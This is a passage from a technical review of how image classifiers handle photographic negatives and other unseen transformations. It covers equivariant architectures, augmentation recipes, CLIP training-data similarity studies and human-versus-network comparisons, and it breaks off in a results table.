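Bergman tested this on handwritten digits of only 8 by 8 pixels. Without biases, accuracy was 84% on ordinary digits and 0.1% on negatives. Adding biases removes the guarantee, but accuracy on negatives rose only to 2%, and accuracy on ordinary digits fell to 81%. Guessing would have given 10%, so both kinds of network were systematically wrong on negatives.

The proof does not cover the networks of Hosseini and colleagues, because those networks use rectifiers, which do not treat positive and negative signals symmetrically. Bergman also notes that a deep network could amplify tiny biases enough that the limit no longer holds. But the first version of the 2017 study reported just under 7% accuracy on MNIST negatives and described this as random classification. With ten classes of nearly equal size, 7% over tens of thousands of images is too low for random guessing, so that network,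 too, was probably making systematic errors.

### Equal accuracy on ordinary images, different accuracy on negatives

The programmer got 47.64%, about seven times the figure in the study they were trying to reproduce. Results on CIFAR-10 also differ between studies.

| Classifier | Ordinary images | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first version (2017) | 99.20% | just under 7% |
| MNIST, final version (2017) | 99.21% | 34.65% |
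| MNIST, independent rebuild (2017) | 99.10% | 47.64% |
| CIFAR-10, Hosseini and colleagues | 84.01% | 47.88% |
| CIFAR-10, Le and Kayal | 82.8% | 32.7% |

On MNIST the three classifiers differ by about a tenth of a percentage point on ordinary images and by about 40 points on negatives. The first version was tested on negatives of the training images, while the rebuild was tested on negatives of images the network had never seen in any form, which should have been harder if anything. The programmer also had to guess several details missing from the published description, including the size of the pooling step, which shrinks the image between layers, and the method for updating the weights. Any of these choices could have caused the difference.

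D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give a general account of such cases in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-back images from the usual source. The procedure selects only for that score, so it does not favour the models that also do well on other images. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training images.

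To test this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On ordinary images the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images did not usefully predict its score on altered ones. Starting from a much larger network pretrained on 300 million images raised the averages considerably, but scores still varied with the seed. On images with very low contrast, the standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

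The size of the spread between copies helps to identify the cause of a failure. If relying on a misleading feature, such as red paint for recognising buses, improves accuracy on the training data, every copy should learn to rely on it and fail to a similar degree. If the training data don't determine how to classify the altered images, the copies should differ. D'Amour and colleagues regard such differences, rather than a uniform drop, as the mark of underspecification.

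By that test, small networks trained on digits are badly underspecified. In *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024) trained an ordinary CNN on coloured digits and tested it on hues missing from training. Its error rate rose from 1.54% on familiar hues to 57.38% on the new ones, and the spread rose from 0.1 to 22 points. With so much variation, one trained network could look fairly robust and another nearly useless, so the range of results on MNIST negatives is not surprising.

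Accuracy on negative photographs varied little between training runs. Le and Kayal trained each of their networks ten times, and the standard deviation on negatives was 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. For Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, it was 0.7, slightly less than on the ordinary images. Because all the copies did similarly badly, the results suggest that networks trained on photographs learn to rely on cues that fail in negatives, such as green as a sign of a frog. The 15-point gap between the two CIFAR-10 studies is far too large to be explained by random seeds, so it probably comes from differences in the networks and their training.

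A score on negatives therefore applies to a particular training recipe, and on digits perhaps only to a single trained network, so 34.65% is not a general figure for CNNs. Training one network once can show that failure is possible, but it gives little evidence of how severe the failure usually is.

### Building the invariance in

Ordinary training may not determine how a network treats negatives, but a designer can, most obviously by adding negatives to the training set. When Bergman did this with the small network that had biases, accuracy on negatives rose from 2% to 69%, but accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 81% to 68%. The network had only 15 neurons between its input and output layers, so it may have lacked the capacity to learn both versions of each digit.

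Bergman instead replaced the pixels with quantities that inversion does not change. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1, inversion flips the sign of every pixel, but the product of two pixels stays the same. Networks that received the product of each pixel and its right-hand neighbour scored 84% without biases and 87% with them, and their scores on negatives were identical because the inputs were the same. The square of each pixel is also unaffected by inversion, but it discards whether the pixel was light or dark relative to the others, and accuracy with squares was only about 65%.

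Le and Kayal applied a similar idea to photographs. They designed a first-layer unit that detects an edge whichever side is lighter:

output = Σ α_c |w·(p_c − mean of p_c)| + b

The sum is over the three colour channels c, where p_c is the patch of pixels in channel c, w is a filter shared by all channels, and α_c is a positive weight. Subtracting the mean removes the constant 1 that inversion introduces, and the absolute value removes the change of sign. For example, the pixels 0.2 and 0.9 become −0.35 and 0.35 after subtraction, and the earlier filter (−1, +1) gives 0.7. The inverted pixels 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.35 and −0.35, so the filter gives −0.7, and the absolute value is again 0.7.

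A single standard filter can't detect edges regardless of colour, whatever its weights. If it responds strongly to a change from dark to light, it responds weakly to the opposite change, and no single threshold detects both. In Le and Kayal's test with randomly coloured edges, a standard filter distinguished edges from noise with about 50% accuracy, which is chance level. A small network with three filters and a layer to combine them was almost perfect. An ordinary CNN can therefore detect edges regardless of colour, but only if it learns to combine filters.

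They then compared standard networks with networks that had edge units in the first layer. They also trained some networks of each kind on colour-shifted copies, which have altered hues and saturation but are not negatives. The networks were versions of two common CNN designs, VGG for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet.

| Network | Ordinary | Negatives | Colour-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 82.8% | 32.7% | 61.4% |
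| CIFAR-10, edge units | 77.5% | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, colour-shifted training | 82.3% | 51.3% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 81.1% | 81.1% | 80.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, standard | 52.4% | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, edge units | 44.1% | 42.5% | 33.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, colour-shifted training | 48.6% | 19.7% | 46.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, both | 42.3% | 41.6% | 41.2% |

Edge units nearly closed the gap between ordinary images and negatives. They helped less with colour shifts, which change the size of the differences between pixels as well as their direction. Training on colour-shifted copies almost removed the loss of accuracy on the shifts used in training, but recovered only part of the loss on negatives. With both measures together, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell by less than two points on ordinary images and was almost as high on negatives. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy on ordinary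 images fell by about ten points. This may be because finer distinctions among 200 classes depend more on colour, although Le and Kayal point out that researchers have spent years tuning the rest of these networks to work with a standard first layer.

Throwing away colour is clearly wrong when colour is part of the answer. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, distinguish two properties that a designer might want. A network is invariant to a transformation if its output stays the same when the input changes. It is equivariant if its output changes in a known, orderly way:

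Φ(T x) = T′ Φ(x)

Here Φ is the network or one of its layers, T is the transformation of the image, and T′ is the matching change in the output. Invariance is the special case in which T′ leaves the output unchanged. An equivariant layer can use the same shape detector for red and blue objects and still preserve their colour in its output.

They showed the difference with coloured digits in 30 classes, one for each pairing of ten digits with three colours. Some classes had very few training examples. An ordinary network averaged 71.6% accuracy, and one with layers equivariant to hue shifts averaged 91.4%, because what it learned about the shape of a red 7 also helped it recognise a rare blue 7. A network that saw the digits only in grey averaged 24.2%. Someone who recognised every digit but had to guess among three colours would score about 33%, so most of that loss was unavoidable without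 colour. Complete invariance to inversion would similarly reduce accuracy wherever classes differ in lightness, as white and black swans do.

Hue is easy to handle because it forms a circle. Lightness runs from black to white, so a shift of 0.5 pushes the brighter pixels past the end of the scale, and earlier networks clipped those values at white. *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this clipping inside the network by bending the scale into a circle that runs from black to white and back to black. The network processes several copies of each image, each shifted a fixed distance around the circle.

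This design comes close to covering negatives. It describes colour by hue, saturation and lightness (HSL). Taking the negative of a colour turns its hue by half a circle, keeps its saturation, and changes its lightness to 1 minus the original. Half a turn on the lightness circle makes the same change to lightness, for example taking 0.2 to 0.8, so the network always processes a copy of the image with its lightness reversed.

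The guarantee does not cover negatives, however, because the order of the copies matters. With four copies spaced a quarter-turn apart, a pixel with lightness 0.2 takes the values 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3. In the negative, the pixel starts at 0.8 and takes the values 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3. These are the same four values, but they run around the circle in the opposite direction. The network's layers are built to handle a change in the sequence's starting point, but not a reversal. A designer would have to add reversal to the changes that the layers handle.

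Yang, Xu and colleagues tested their design on shifts. Although the design is "perfect" mathematically, it reduced errors without eliminating them. On photographs of toys, the error rate under low lighting fell from 37.7% for an ordinary network to 11.1% for their best version. On CIFAR-10 images with lightness reduced by 0.5, it fell from 36.8% to 25.3%. A reduction that large turns every pixel in the darker half of the scale black, and no architecture can recover the lost detail. The extra copies also take more computing time, and the networks can do worse than ordinary ones when the colours of the test images hardly differ from those in training.

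The approach has since spread from classification to robotics. In *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built the lightness circle into the part of a robot's controller that processes camera images. This controller completed more tasks than the alternatives under every lighting change they tested, both in simulation and on a real robot arm, and did as well as a standard controller when the lighting had not changed. They note that the guarantee is exact only for uniform shifts that keep every pixel within range. Robustness to a brighter room is more useful than robustness to inversion, so it makes sense that recent designers have aimed at shifts.

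### Whether failure on negatives means a lack of "semantics"

In the first version of their study, Hosseini and Poovendran conjectured that networks trained on raw data "do not recognize the semantics of the objects" and memorise their inputs instead. They argued that such networks have enough capacity to memorise an entire training set, and that held-out images usually lie close to some training image, so a network could label them correctly by resemblance alone. This method fails on negatives because they lie far from every training image. In the final version, they wrote more cautiously that CNNs "perform poorly in recognizing the semantics of objects".

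A simpler explanation is that nothing in training required this invariance. A rule that depends on which side of an edge is lighter fits ordinary images as well as a rule that ignores the direction of contrast, and sometimes better.

The edge units are the best evidence for the simpler explanation. They replace one calculation in the first layer, which processes patches a few pixels wide and can't contain any concept of a frog or a ship. If a network failed on negatives because it didn't understand what a frog is, this change should not have helped much, but it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 negatives from 32.7% to 76.3%. It seems far more likely that accuracy on negatives was never a good measure of such understanding than that the edge units supplied it. Success on negatives would therefore be weak evidence of understanding too.

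A classifier that fails on negative images may not have merely memorised its training images. People often fail to name familiar faces in negative, even though they have learned more than particular photographs of those faces. Like people, classifiers rely on regularities in what they have seen. De and Pedersen, in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, removed the red and green channels from ImageNet photographs, leaving only blue. A standard ResNet's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 18.6%, and networks often mislabelled the blue pictures as jellyfish or other underwater things, because blue light and water are connected in the training images. The best of the larger networks with richer training kept about 65% accuracy on the same pictures, so the weakness depends heavily on what and how a network learns.

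Pure memorising also explains the CIFAR-10 result poorly. The network classified 47.88% of negatives correctly, while random guessing among the ten classes would get about 10%, so it must have learned a fair amount that still applies when light and dark are reversed.

Hosseini and colleagues have a good reply to the simpler explanation. People can recognise negatives of traffic signs without any training on them, and a method that needs examples of every possible change will always miss some, which is a serious problem for a driverless car. The later experiments don't refute this. Adding negatives to the training set, as some standard augmentation recipes now do, or building edge units into the first layer helps a network handle one known change but doesn't prepare it for others. Similarly, the networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on one kind of noise failed on another.

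A more direct test of Hosseini and Poovendran's conjecture would add negatives of only half the classes to the training set. For example, a network could be trained on ordinary pictures of all ten CIFAR-10 classes and on negatives of five, including cars and ships but not frogs. If it then recognised negatives of frogs, it would have learned that inversion doesn't change what an object is. If it recognised only negatives of the five classes it had seen inverted in training, it would have learned ten ordinary appearances and five inverted ones, which is much closer to what Hosseini and Poovendran meant by memorising.

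## Studies of what the training data contain

Researchers can choose every training image for a small network, but large classifiers are trained on hundreds of millions of images, too many for anyone to look through. Testers therefore have to find out indirectly whether the training images include a given transformation. They can read the augmentation recipe, search the captions, use software to find similar images, or remove suspect images and retrain the classifier.

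### Augmentation recipes

The training recipe is the quickest thing to check, and it can show whether a classifier was trained on negatives. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) introduced a program that searches for the augmentations that most improve accuracy on ordinary held-out images. It chooses from 16 operations, most of them standard functions in a popular Python image library. Invert produces the negative of an image. Solarize inverts only the pixels above a brightness threshold, so a white sky turns black while a dark road stays the same.

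For each dataset, the search produced 25 pairs of operations. During training, the program picks a pair at random for each image and applies each operation in it with a set probability. In the ImageNet recipe, Invert appears in three pairs, each time with probability 0.6, so the share of images inverted is

3/25 × 0.6 = 7.2%

The same calculation gives the other figures below, counting only operations with a probability above zero.

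| Dataset | Pairs with Invert | Images inverted | Images solarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3 of 25 | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 12 of 25 | 30.4% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 of 25 | 0.8% | 7.6% |

Invert is common for house numbers because, as Cubuk and colleagues explain, a digit's own colour matters less than its contrast with the background.

The program inverts only a small share of images on each pass through the training set, but it draws again each time, so the inversions add up. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 270 passes received each photograph in inverted form about 19 times on average. Cubuk and colleagues describe Invert as almost never used on CIFAR-10, but over the 1,800 passes of their longest training runs, a network would still receive each picture inverted about 14 times. Not all of these images are exact negatives, because in two of the three ImageNet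 pairs a second operation always evens out the spread of brightness values after the inversion. Light and dark are still swapped in those images.

Colour inversion is no longer unseen for a classifier trained with this ImageNet recipe. Developers with no interest in negatives still have a reason to use the recipe, because it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.3% to 77.6%. It also improved classifiers of flowers, pets, cars and aircraft, so inverted images can appear in the training data of systems for other tasks.

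Later recipes reused the same operations. *Faster AutoAugment* (2019) uses all 16, including Invert and Solarize. AugMix, designed to make classifiers robust to distortions, uses nine, including Solarize. A tester therefore needs the list of operations and their probabilities, because a model trained "with augmentation" may have seen only mirrored copies or thousands of negatives.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

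A transformation left out of training can still produce images that partly resemble the training images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with various augmentations that did not include motion blur, then tested them on it. Networks trained with geometric changes did much better than one trained without any of these augmentations, while colour changes brought no gain. The augmentation methods overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and overlaying shifted copies of a picture makes it look blurred.

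They then looked for a way to measure such resemblance. They took the outputs of a trained network's last hidden layer, called features, and described each transformation t by the average change it makes to them:

f(t) = mean over images x of [features of t(x) − features of x]

The distance between a recipe and a distortion c is then the distance to the closest augmentation a in a large sample from the recipe:

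d = min over a of ‖f(a) − mean f(c)‖

The formula uses the closest augmentation rather than the average one because networks can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered pixels of extreme brightness), the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise. The CIFAR-10 recipe might therefore make negatives familiar even though only 0.8% of its images are inverted.

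They compared 512 recipes, one for every combination of nine basic operations, on 15 standard distortions. For 12 of the 15, recipes closer to the distortion generally gave lower error on it, with a rank correlation between distance and error above 0.6. Some resemblances are easy to overlook. For example, solarize brought a recipe much closer to impulse noise, because both put bright pixels into the image.

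If data augmentation improves test results because the augmentations resemble the test distortions, the gains should shrink on distortions unlike those in the usual tests. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new distortions and selected the ten least similar to ImageNet-C, a widely used set of distorted ImageNet photographs. They adjusted the strengths so that both sets were about equally hard for a network trained with only default augmentation.

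| Recipe | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |

Every special augmentation recipe tested did worse on the new set. Patch Gaussian's advantage over default augmentation fell from 8.8 points to 1.1. AugMix's fell only from 8.9 to 5.3, so a broad recipe does seem to help with unfamiliar distortions too. Several robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, which makes it less likely that the new distortions are simply harder. The distance measure has flaws, though, and placed one new kind of noise far from impulse noise even though the two are conceptually similar.

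*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as still a dominant way of making classifiers robust, so this problem affects current models too. It also affects tests with negatives. For example, Le and Kayal's networks recognised more negatives after training on colour-shifted copies that included no negatives. A transformation can therefore be more or less unseen, and a tester should report the most similar operation in the training recipe even when the exact one is absent.

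### Searching captions and features

A recipe lists only the transformations that developers add on purpose. The collected images may already include scanned film, posters with inverted colours, or screenshots from a phone set to invert its display. If the dataset is public, the tester can search its captions. Li and colleagues searched LAION's captions for the names of the standard distortions and easily found images with those distortions.

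Finding such images proves that the transformation is present, but failing to find any is only weak evidence that it is absent, because people usually caption a picture with what it shows. Someone who posts a colour-inverted photograph of a bus may well write only "bus". The word "negative" is also used for many other things, such as test results and opinions, so most captions containing it probably have nothing to do with inverted colours.

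Searching by image does not rely on captions. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images to captions, to search by image. CLIP's image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, or vector. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the pictures are, and is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The researchers searched LAION-400M, a public web-scale dataset, for images similar to those in several test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the ImageNet classes.

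About 3.1% of the test sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training images. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches without a similar counterpart (similarity about 0.38) and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. This correlation between similarity and accuracy may not be causal, because a sketch that shows an object in a typical way may be both easier to recognise and more likely to have a close match on the web.

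Another difficulty is that "similar" can refer to what a picture shows or to how it was processed. In a 2025 conference paper, *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues examined 47 encoders. They varied the JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing of images, often too subtly for people to notice, and trained a simple classifier to identify the processing from an encoder's output alone. With CLIP-type encoders, the classifier's accuracy could exceed 80% for each type of processing, whereas guessing would give about 17% for compression and 33% for the other two.

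These traces can change which images are a picture's nearest neighbours. In one example with a strongly affected encoder, four of a picture's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its class when all the images had the same compression. The number rose to eight when only images of that class shared the picture's compression, and fell to two when only images of other classes did.

The nearest neighbour of a photographic negative of a bus could be an ordinary photo of a bus or a negative of a chair, and only the chair would suggest that the training data contain negatives. A similarity score does not distinguish these cases, so the tester has to look at the neighbours. An encoder that is insensitive to image processing would be particularly bad for this search because it would return ordinary buses even if the dataset were full of negatives.

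### Removing images and retraining

Researchers can test whether similar training images cause a high score by removing those images and retraining the model, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did in a 2023 study. They started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images and added ImageNet's training images. For each test sketch, they measured its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image and deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that. The remaining data were no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

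Removing the close matches took out 8.3 million training images, about 4% of the total. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% for one trained on all the images. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs hardly changed, falling from 68.7% to 68.3%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on photographs, would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, so the close matches accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage. The result was similar for ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, where removing 5.7 million images lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

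Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP had learned more general features from the size and variety of its data. A year later, a partly overlapping team (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tried a much more thorough removal in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They wanted to remove a whole domain, meaning all images of a certain style. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of these to train classifiers to sort the rest of the dataset. They set the confidence threshold so that the classifications they accepted were right 98% of the time on a validation set, and obtained 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

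They then trained CLIP models from scratch on equally large datasets with and without renditions, and tested them on images they had sorted the same way.

| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 41 million natural images, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

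On most rendition tests, models trained only on natural images reached about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on random LAION images. This held for training sets of both 4 million and 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP trained without renditions generalises about as poorly as models trained on ImageNet. They also trained models only on renditions, and found natural images much more useful than renditions for recognising natural images.

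The two studies' results are compatible, despite seeming to disagree, because the studies removed different images. The 2023 team removed a web sketch of a dog if it closely resembled a test sketch, but left sketches of cats and chairs in place. The 2024 team ran its classifiers on a training set from the earlier study that had been stripped of close matches to all the tests, and found that at least 6.4% of the images, more than 11 million, were still renditions. The 2023 models had therefore been trained on many sketches, but not on ones very similar to the test images. Similarly, deleting every inverted bus from a training set would leave inverted chairs, from which a classifier could still learn that swapping light and dark does not change the object.

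The 2024 removal was also imperfect, since at 98% precision about a million of the 57 million remaining images could be something other than natural. Networks can learn from rare examples, so if some of these images are renditions, the 17.8% may overstate how well CLIP handles a style absent from its training data. The strict threshold also discarded more than half of the natural images, but this does not explain the fall in accuracy, because training on the filtered images gave slightly higher accuracy on natural images than training on random LAION images.

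The 57 million natural images would not be a safe training set for a test with photographic negatives, because they could include some. The labelling rules depended on texture, so photographs with minor filters counted as natural, while pictures with flat or simplified textures counted as renditions. An inverted photograph keeps its fine texture, so the classifiers may well have labelled it natural.

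Building a detector for negatives should be easier than building one for renditions. A computer can produce labelled examples by inverting any number of photographs, whereas labelling renditions requires judgements such as whether a tattoo counts as a sketch. The main problem would be that negatives are probably rare. If 1 in 10,000 of 200 million images were a negative, there would be 20,000 to find. A detector that found them all but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other images would also return about 200,000 ordinary ones. People would have to sort through the results, or at least a sample of them, which is manageable. Retraining is a bigger job. The CLIP models in these two studies each took several days to train on up to eight specialised processors, and the largest current models would take far more.

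### Whether other styles can substitute for the missing one

Sketches are not entirely unfamiliar to a model trained on many cartoons and paintings, even if its training data contain no sketches. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested how much this variety helps. They trained CLIP models on photographs plus chosen combinations of clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches, keeping the training sets comparable in size. They tested all the models on classifying sketches of the same objects.

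Some models were also trained on sketches of other objects. These objects belonged either to rival classes, which were possible wrong answers in the test, or to unrelated classes, which were not among the possible answers.

| Training images | Accuracy on test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs, sketches of rival classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs, sketches of unrelated classes | 27.1% |
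| Photographs, four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles, sketches of rival classes | 28.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles, sketches of unrelated classes | 36.9% |
| Photographs, all five styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding the four other styles raised accuracy by more than ten points, although none of the added images were sketches. This is good evidence that varied training data help a model classify images in a style it has not seen, but clip art and doodles also rely on outlines, so some of the gain may come from their resemblance to sketches. The best model that had not seen sketches of the tested objects still scored about seven points lower than the model that had.

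Sketches of rival classes did not help. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned the shortcut of assigning any sketch to one of the classes that appeared as sketches in training. The gain from sketches of unrelated classes supports this explanation.

This matters for the experiment proposed earlier, in which a network would train on negatives of only half the CIFAR-10 classes. If the training data included inverted cars and ships but no inverted frogs, the network might classify an inverted frog as a ship because all the inverted pictures in training had belonged to a few classes. Failure would then be weak evidence that the network could not apply what it had learned about inversion to new objects. A better design would train the network on negatives of objects that are not possible answers in the test.

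Variety in the training data did not help with every style. A model trained on doodles of some classes and on all the other styles correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from those classes and 1.7% of doodles from the rest. Kempf and colleagues found that the model processed doodles largely separately from other pictures, with fewer shared features in its intermediate layers. Some captions named the style, but rewriting them did not solve the problem.

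These results also suggest why CLIP lost so little accuracy in the 2023 removal experiment. Its training data still included many styles, as well as sketches of many other things, which is close to the most favourable conditions in the table. Kempf and colleagues offer this only as a likely explanation, and their training sets were much smaller than CLIP's, from about half a million to 10 million images. None of their styles was a colour negative, so it is unknown how much this variety helps with inversion.

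### Models with unpublished training data

Developers of commercial models often publish neither the training images nor the full training recipe, which rules out all these checks. Testers can still make a reasonable guess from public datasets. Blur, compression and sketches are common in LAION, so a closed model trained on web images has almost certainly seen them. It is less certain that the model has seen negatives, but published recipes have included them since 2018 and they take one line of code to produce, so it is safest to assume that a closed model may have trained on them.

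Such a model may therefore score high on negatives because it was trained on them. A low score is easier to interpret because, if people can recognise the images, the model has failed whether or not its training data included negatives, though the failure is more surprising if they did.

A tester can ensure that a model has not trained on a particular transformation by inventing it after the model's release. The model's training may still have included something similar, so the new transformation should differ clearly from the common operations. It stays new only for a while, because developers can train their next model on a published test.

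Comparing new and old transformations can also give evidence about what the training data contain. Suppose people find negatives and several newly invented transformations equally easy, but a model scores 95% on negatives and about 40% on all the new ones. Training on negatives would be a plausible explanation, but not the only one, because a transformation that is easy for people can be hard for a network for reasons other than a lack of training on it.

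Some developers let users obtain an encoder's output, which a tester could check for the processing traces that Ramos and colleagues measured. The traces were weakest in self-supervised models, which learn without labels and usually train on heavily altered copies of images. When Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model with and without augmentations, the augmentations reduced the traces. Strong traces are therefore evidence that a developer used little augmentation, but the evidence is weak because many classifiers with one particular architecture, ConvNeXt, also showed strong traces. Ramos and colleagues could not identify the cause with certainty, partly because many developers keep their data and training details private. Even a reliable sign of heavy augmentation would not show whether the augmentations included Invert.

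Developers could answer much of this without releasing any images. They could publish their augmentation operations with the probability of each, and report how many negatives a detector finds in their training data.

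## Laboratory comparisons of people and classifiers

A newly invented transformation is almost certainly unseen by existing models, but experiments are still needed to measure how well people recognise the transformed images. The fairest way is to give people and classifiers the same images and, as far as possible, the same task. Researchers in Tübingen developed a method for this in 2018, and most later comparisons follow it.

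### The shared task

Someone who sees a German shepherd will usually say "dog", whereas ImageNet has separate classes for more than a hundred breeds. Geirhos and colleagues therefore grouped some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 16 everyday categories, including dog, car, chair, knife and clock. People answered by clicking one of 16 icons.

For a network, the researchers had to convert probabilities for ImageNet classes into a choice among the 16. In 2018 they added up the probabilities within each everyday class and took the largest total, which favours large groups. Suppose a network has no idea what a picture shows and gives each of the 1,000 classes 0.1%. The largest everyday class contains 109 ImageNet classes and gets 10.9%, while a class containing only one gets 0.1%. They later showed that the average is the right score if the 16 classes are equally common:

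score(C) = (1/|C|) Σ p(c | image)

Here C is an everyday class, |C| is the number of ImageNet classes in it, and the sum runs over those classes. The old method had understated a network's accuracy on some noisy images by up to 10 percentage points, but this did not change the study's conclusions. Later studies used the average.

Each trial in the 2018 experiments lasted just over two seconds. Participants looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds, then saw the image for 200 and a patch of noise, called a mask, for another 200. They then had 1.5 seconds to answer. Most experiments had only five or six participants, but each gave more than a thousand answers, sitting in a dark room at a fixed distance from a calibrated screen. This is common practice in research on perception, where precise measurements of a few people are often more useful than rough measurements of many.

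The short viewing time makes people more comparable with the networks. An ordinary classifier passes an image through its layers once, in one direction, while the brain also sends signals back from later stages to earlier ones. People can recognise a normal photograph within about 200 milliseconds, probably mostly on the first pass, and the mask limits further processing. But people may do worse than they would with a longer look, so beating them in the Tübingen experiments is a much weaker result than beating people who had time to look around the picture. LAION-C's participants had 2.5 seconds for each image and another two to answer. The longer time is also better for deciding whether an image is recognisable at all.

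### When people were well ahead

The 2018 study is now mainly of historical interest, since it tested GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, three CNNs trained on ImageNet. It consisted of twelve experiments, one for each way of altering the images, with 82,880 trials in total.

People did much better than the networks on blurred images, high-pass filtered images, rotated images and images with uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. They also did much better on three versions of the eidolon distortion, which scrambles the image locally. Their lead was small on low-contrast images and on two other distortions: power equalisation, which gives every image the same mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and phase noise, which keeps an image's own mixture but shifts the patterns by random amounts. The networks did about as well as people on greyscale images and images with opponent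 colours.

Networks did far better on opponent colours than on negatives. Swapping opponent colours leaves luminance unchanged, so the obvious explanation is that negatives are hard for networks because lightness is reversed. The studies of negatives used different networks and classes, which could account for part of the difference. But Le and Kayal's standard networks also did much better on shifted hues and saturations than on negatives, although the colour shifts did lower their accuracy. Neither the 2018 study nor its successors tested full negatives, so they don't directly compare networks with people on them.

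As the distortions grew stronger, the networks also began to favour a few answers. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of answers that name class i. Sixteen equally common answers give 4 bits, and a single repeated answer gives 0. People's answers stayed spread over the classes even when they were often wrong, but ResNet-152 called almost every image with strong noise a bottle. On images with phase noise it mostly chose dog or bird. Adding up probabilities may have encouraged the dogs, since so many ImageNet classes are breeds.

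The researchers then trained new networks on distorted images. A network trained on one distortion consistently beat people on that distortion, so the architecture could handle it, but what the network learned seldom carried over to other distortions. In the clearest case, mentioned earlier, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) performed at chance level on uniform noise. People were not formally tested on salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons suggested that they find the two kinds of noise about equally difficult.

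Training on more kinds of distortion barely helped with unseen ones. The researchers trained one network on every distortion in the set except uniform noise, and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Each scored between 11% and 14% on the noise left out of its training, compared with 6.25% for chance and over 70% for networks trained on that noise. This is strong evidence that a network can do well on a long list of distortions without becoming robust in general, but the networks were small by current standards and trained on only about a fifth of ImageNet.

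### Larger training sets narrow the gap

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with many more models in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. In 2018 each person had received a different selection of images, which was enough to measure accuracy but not to compare errors image by image. This time several people judged the same images. The researchers also added sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs with the texture of a painting, and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. In total, they tested 52 models and collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 datasets.

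The analysis excludes conditions in which people averaged below 20% accuracy, because comparing a model's errors with guesses is of little use. The table gives results for some of the models, averaged over the 17 datasets.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.3 million | 50.1% | 0.240 |
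| ResNet-50, semi-weakly supervised | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
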